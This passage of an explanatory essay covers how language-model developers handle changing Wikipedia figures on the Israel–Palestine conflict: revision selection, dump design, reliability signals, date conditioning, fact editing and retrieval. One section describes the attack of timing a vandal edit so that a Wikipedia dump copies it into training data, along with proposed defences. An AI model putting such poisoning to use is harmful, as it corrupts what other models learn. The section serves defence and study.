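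A developer could also take the revision that stood longest in a chosen window. From Monday evening to Wednesday noon, that is again A, which stood for 14 hours. If the developer uses the revisions' fingerprints to identify matching texts and adds up their hours, the text shared by B, D and F comes first with 15 hours. If the officials had announced the new toll an hour later, 300 would have come first instead. This rule generally favours old claims, because a correction can't be chosen until it has stood longer than the claim it replaced.

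Keeping both A and F preserves the change from 300 to 180, but only if each version has a date. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that a model may conflate several versions of a fact if nothing marks when each one applied. The developer must also exempt these articles from deduplication, which would probably treat the two versions as copies and discard one.

Dropping articles on unfolding events removes their early errors but also the rest of their content. The model then learns about the event from news stories and republished copies of the article, as Falcon-RW did when its web collection excluded wikipedia.org. The developer also has to decide when an event has stopped unfolding. The al-Ahli article's conclusion about the cause changed after January 2024, at least three months after the explosion.

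For most articles, the latest revision is the best default, because later text usually has better figures. For articles on the Israel–Palestine conflict, it seems worth also keeping an earlier dated version if the toll or the account of the cause has changed. A developer who trains on an old dump should also search it for figures that the original sources have since corrected, such as "1,400", because no rule based on how long text has stood unchanged can detect them.

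### Proposed changes to the dumps

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikimedia makes its dumps, both aimed at people who time a bad edit so that it gets copied. One was to copy the articles in random order. An attacker who can't predict when the dump will reach an article has to keep the bad edit on the page for much longer. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism and the copying takes 24 hours, the share of articles protected is about

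1 − 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 90%

This assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit.

The more thorough proposal was to copy each article, hold the copy, and then apply any corrections or reverts that trusted editors had made in the meantime. Based on measurements of how quickly editors revert vandalism, holding copies for a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as much of it. The longer hold would help less with rarely edited articles, languages that have few moderators, and changes too subtle for readers to notice.

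The researchers told Wikimedia about both proposals. They reported no change by Wikimedia, but said that six image datasets had adopted a separate defence, which uses fingerprints to show when an image has changed. The switch to monthly dumps in January 2026 was not one of the two proposals.

A one-day hold could have kept "500 killed" out of a copy made on the night of the al-Ahli explosion, since the health ministry published its figure of 471 the next day. It would not have kept out Israel's initial count of 1,400 killed in the October 7 attack, which stood for about a month. It would also be difficult to decide which editors to trust on this topic, since the Arbitration Committee has banned some of the most experienced.

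### Wikimedia's reliability signals

Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid data service, supplies signals with each revision that can help developers decide whether to use it. It added three of these in May 2024, according to its *API Changelog*: a breaking-news flag, a revert-risk score and a record of maintenance tags such as "citation needed". Its *Data Model and Data Dictionary* still lists all three in the current format, along with newer scores for missing and unreliable references. Developers set their own thresholds.

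The revert-risk score is a program's estimate of how likely editors are to undo an edit. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* gives a sample revision with a probability of 74%, in which case a cautious developer could wait for the next revision. But Wikimedia's draft description of one such program, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, says it predicts reverts whether or not the editor meant well. In an edit war, an accurate sentence can be as likely to be removed as an inaccurate one. An edit that added the figure 1,400 to an article in October 2023, with a source, would probably have received a low score.

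The breaking-news flag detects sudden bursts of editing. In the original trial, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigation* (2022), it applied to new articles and stayed on for 24 hours. A flag like that on the al-Ahli article would have expired before the dump of 20 October 2023. Engineers expected to extend the flag later, and the copy of their plan in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Breaking News {Content Integrity}* still lists the work as open. A developer who wants to exclude unfolding events would need a period longer than 24 hours.

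A separate record of maintenance tags is useful because cleaning often strips them from the text. In September 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise replaced a yes-or-no field for missing citations with a count of the "citation needed" tags. An article with a count of zero may still contain uncited claims that nobody has tagged.

Some users also get less complete signals. The reference scores launched in March 2025 for six European languages, and the changelog lists no extension to Arabic or Hebrew. The downloadable Structured Contents files, which divide articles into labelled parts, did not include Arabic until October 2026 and were still in a test phase. They also omit the field that shows whether a page is locked, so anyone using them would have to look up a lock like the one on "Gaza genocide" separately.

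Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* describes the signals as a record of editors' behaviour, not as judgements of accuracy or truth. Used that way, they can point a person to the articles that need checking. A free account is enough for such a check. Since June 2026 it has allowed 50,000 article requests a month, up from 5,000, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026). That allows about nine fetches a month of each of the roughly 5,400 pages that carry the notice of the conflict's special rules.

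### What revision dates add

If a dataset keeps the date of every revision, a developer who learns of a correction can list the articles saved before it and check only those. When Israel lowered its death toll, for example, any article last edited before that day might have needed checking. Without dates, the developer has to search the whole dataset or reconstruct the revisions from Wikipedia's public history.

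The developer can also put the date at the top of each article during training, so that the model can link each toll to its period. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a similar method that uses web addresses. For the first 90% of training, each document has its address above it, and the model learns to predict the document but not the address. The last 10% uses documents without addresses, because models trained only on documents with addresses did worse when the addresses were later missing.

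Dates would need their own test, and labels can have drawbacks. In experiments on artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were reading from a short prompt, though not from a long one. This may matter for questions about a death toll, which are usually short.

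### Changing what a model has learned

A developer training a new model can repeat the intended Wikipedia dump, as the Pile did, so that it outweighs older copies. This takes little effort, but it also reinforces every error in the dump. For example, the misquoted Human Rights Watch finding on airstrikes would appear three times instead of once.

Another option is to train on web crawls in date order. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained one 6-billion-parameter model on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in order and another on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024, using 2.5 trillion tokens for each. The two did about equally well on general tests, but on more than 7,000 questions about facts that change from year to year, the model trained in date order was more up to date. The shuffled model did best on older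 years, possibly because older facts had appeared more often. The comparison is inexact because the date ranges differ, although the researchers compared the models only on knowledge up to 2024.

Models trained in date order may also be easier to correct. In experiments with invented people, Zhao and Zhu found that such models needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a changed or new fact than models trained on shuffled records. But they forget earlier years, which would matter if someone asked what Israel had reported in October 2023.

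Continued training updates an existing model with newer text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tried it on six open-weight models, using educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. They then tested the models with questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved overall on events after their cutoff, but many answers that had been right became wrong. On true-or-false questions about those events, OLMo 2 7B changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong. Llama 3.2 1B lost slightly more correct answers than it gained. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing, since a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time.

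A selection of 6 billion tokens of higher-quality pages worked about as well as a broader one of 40 billion, so a developer might do better with a small set of corrected articles than with a full new crawl.

New crawls also repeat old claims. About 60–70% of the addresses in the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used had been crawled before, and they credit this repetition with improving the models' memory of older facts. Repeated pages about al-Ahli could include the first night's uncorrected stories, so continued training might reinforce "500 killed" while teaching the model about 2025.

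Deliberately adding old data has a similar drawback. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated models month by month on 114 web crawls and found that the models forgot much of the older web unless some old text stayed in the mix. With old text included, the models nearly matched ones retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computing, but they did worse on fast-changing subjects such as the programming library PyTorch. The group also kept near-duplicates across months by default, because removing them might discard updated pages where only a few key facts had changed, as happens when an article replaces 1,400 with 1,200.

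Even when an update works, the old claim may remain in the model. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested a model that learned facts one after another. When the model could no longer answer questions about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, the statement of that fact still kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. When asked about these seemingly forgotten facts, the model gave the newest fact it had learned in 68.8% of its answers. A developer who updates many casualty tolls in turn should therefore check that the model doesn't give the most recently learned toll for every attack.

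Fact editing tries to avoid retraining by changing the few parameters that link a subject to a fact. A well-known method, ROME, treats part of the model as a store of paired subjects and facts and rewrites one pair. MEMIT spreads many such changes over several layers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) surveys this work and reports that an edit that works on the edited prompt can become less reliable when people ask natural questions, when the model gives free-form answers, or when edits accumulate. *EtCon* (2025) describes a related failure: the new fact is in the parameters, but the model doesn't use it when generating text.

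An edit from 1,400 to 1,200 might therefore correct the direct answer but leave the old figure in an essay about the war. Related answers, such as how the toll compares with that of an earlier attack, might not change either.

Before trying any of this, a developer can test whether adding a date to the question is enough. Hossain and colleagues tested questions about changes of office-holder. Altering the model's internal activity recovered the newer name in 29–62% of cases, and adding a date recovered it more often. Their automatic detectors could not reliably identify which questions needed this help, scoring between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. An application would therefore have to add a date to every question, and the date would help only if the model had learned the newer fact.

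### Search at answer time

Search gives the model current text along with the question, so nobody has to change its parameters. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared it with other methods on facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025. All the models they tested had cutoffs in 2023. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | New facts, one date | New facts, several dates | Facts from before 2024 |
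|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 11% | 1% | 46% |
| ROME | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| MEMIT | 8% | 1% | 25% |
| WISE, which stores edits separately | 11% | 2% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning | 71% | 4% | 35% |
| Search | 80% | 40% | 11% |
| Search with a timeline (Chronos) | 92% | 64% | 50% |

Fact editing did no better than leaving the model unedited, and two of the three editing methods damaged its older knowledge. The test was demanding because it required a long series of changes, and a single edit might work better. Fine-tuning taught the model many individual facts but not how they had changed over time.

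Ordinary search did best of the standard methods on new facts but badly on old ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on pre-2024 facts fell from 61% without search to 10% with it. The collection it searched covered only 2024 and 2025, so it lacked the right evidence, and the model apparently relied on the results anyway. A search of the whole web wouldn't have that gap, and newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant results. But a question about the al-Ahli explosion could still bring up reports of the later Israeli strike on the same hospital in April 2025.

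Chronos, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, reduces such errors by ranking results by both meaning and time:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−distance in time ÷ τ)

α sets the balance between similarity and closeness in time, and τ sets how quickly the score falls with distance in time. Suppose α is 0.5, τ is six months, and the question is about October 2023. A report on the 2025 strike, about 18 months later, has a similarity of 0.9 and scores 0.45 + 0.02, or about 0.47. A report on the 2023 explosion has a similarity of 0.8 but scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so it ranks first.

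The dates in Chronos show when a fact became true. If a developer used publication dates instead, the formula would favour stories from the night of the explosion over every later correction. A search tool should use the event's date to find the right explosion, then prefer the most recent reliable account of it.

Search can also return uncorrected pages, such as the PBS story whose text still gives 500 deaths. The live Wikipedia article is not fully reliable either, since its introduction in November 2026 stated as fact the unproven claim that "500" was a mistranslation. When a source has corrected its own figure, the safest result is its latest statement. For 7 October that is Israel's current toll, and for al-Ahli it is the ministry's count, attributed to the ministry.

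### Answering contested questions

The right form of answer depends on whether a claim is settled, superseded or contested:

| Status | How to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | State it plainly | The explosion happened in the hospital grounds. |
| Superseded | Give the current figure and its source, and the old one if the question is about that time | Israel puts the toll at about 1,200. In October 2023 it gave about 1,400. |
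| Contested | Say who claims what and since when, and which way the evidence leans | Gaza's health ministry has put the toll at 471 since 18 October 2023. Nobody has verified this, and US intelligence estimated 100 to 300. |

An answer that names the source of a figure stays accurate even if the figure later proves wrong. Including the date lets readers judge whether something may have changed since.

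Asked what caused the al-Ahli explosion, a model could answer:

> Hamas blames an Israeli airstrike, while Israel blames a failed rocket launched by Islamic Jihad, which denies it. Most outside investigators, including Human Rights Watch in November 2023, have leaned towards a Palestinian rocket, but Forensic Architecture disputed part of the evidence in 2024. Nobody has made remnants of the weapon public.

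One objection is that this policy can give weak claims the same standing as strong ones. A reader who sees two accounts side by side may assume the evidence is evenly split, and anyone can cast doubt on a finding by continuing to deny it.

A model can name the source of each claim while still giving some claims more space than others and including the evidence. The answer above includes the view most investigators lean toward, which Wikipedia's 2026 introduction omits. It also leaves out claims that people made and then withdrew, such as the Israeli aide's deleted post about a strike on a Hamas base. If one side offers only a denial, the model can point that out.

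Counting investigators is a poor way to weigh their findings because several may emphasise the same evidence, as AP, CNN and the Wall Street Journal did with the Al Jazeera clip. A longer answer should therefore explain the evidence for each conclusion, such as the small crater or the path of the rockets.

The reply is less convincing when the dispute is about a word. Finding a missing weapon fragment would not settle whether "genocide" describes Israel's conduct in Gaza. A model can report who applies the term, who rejects it, and why. Someone still has to choose which institutions to name and in what order, and readers on either side may object to that choice.
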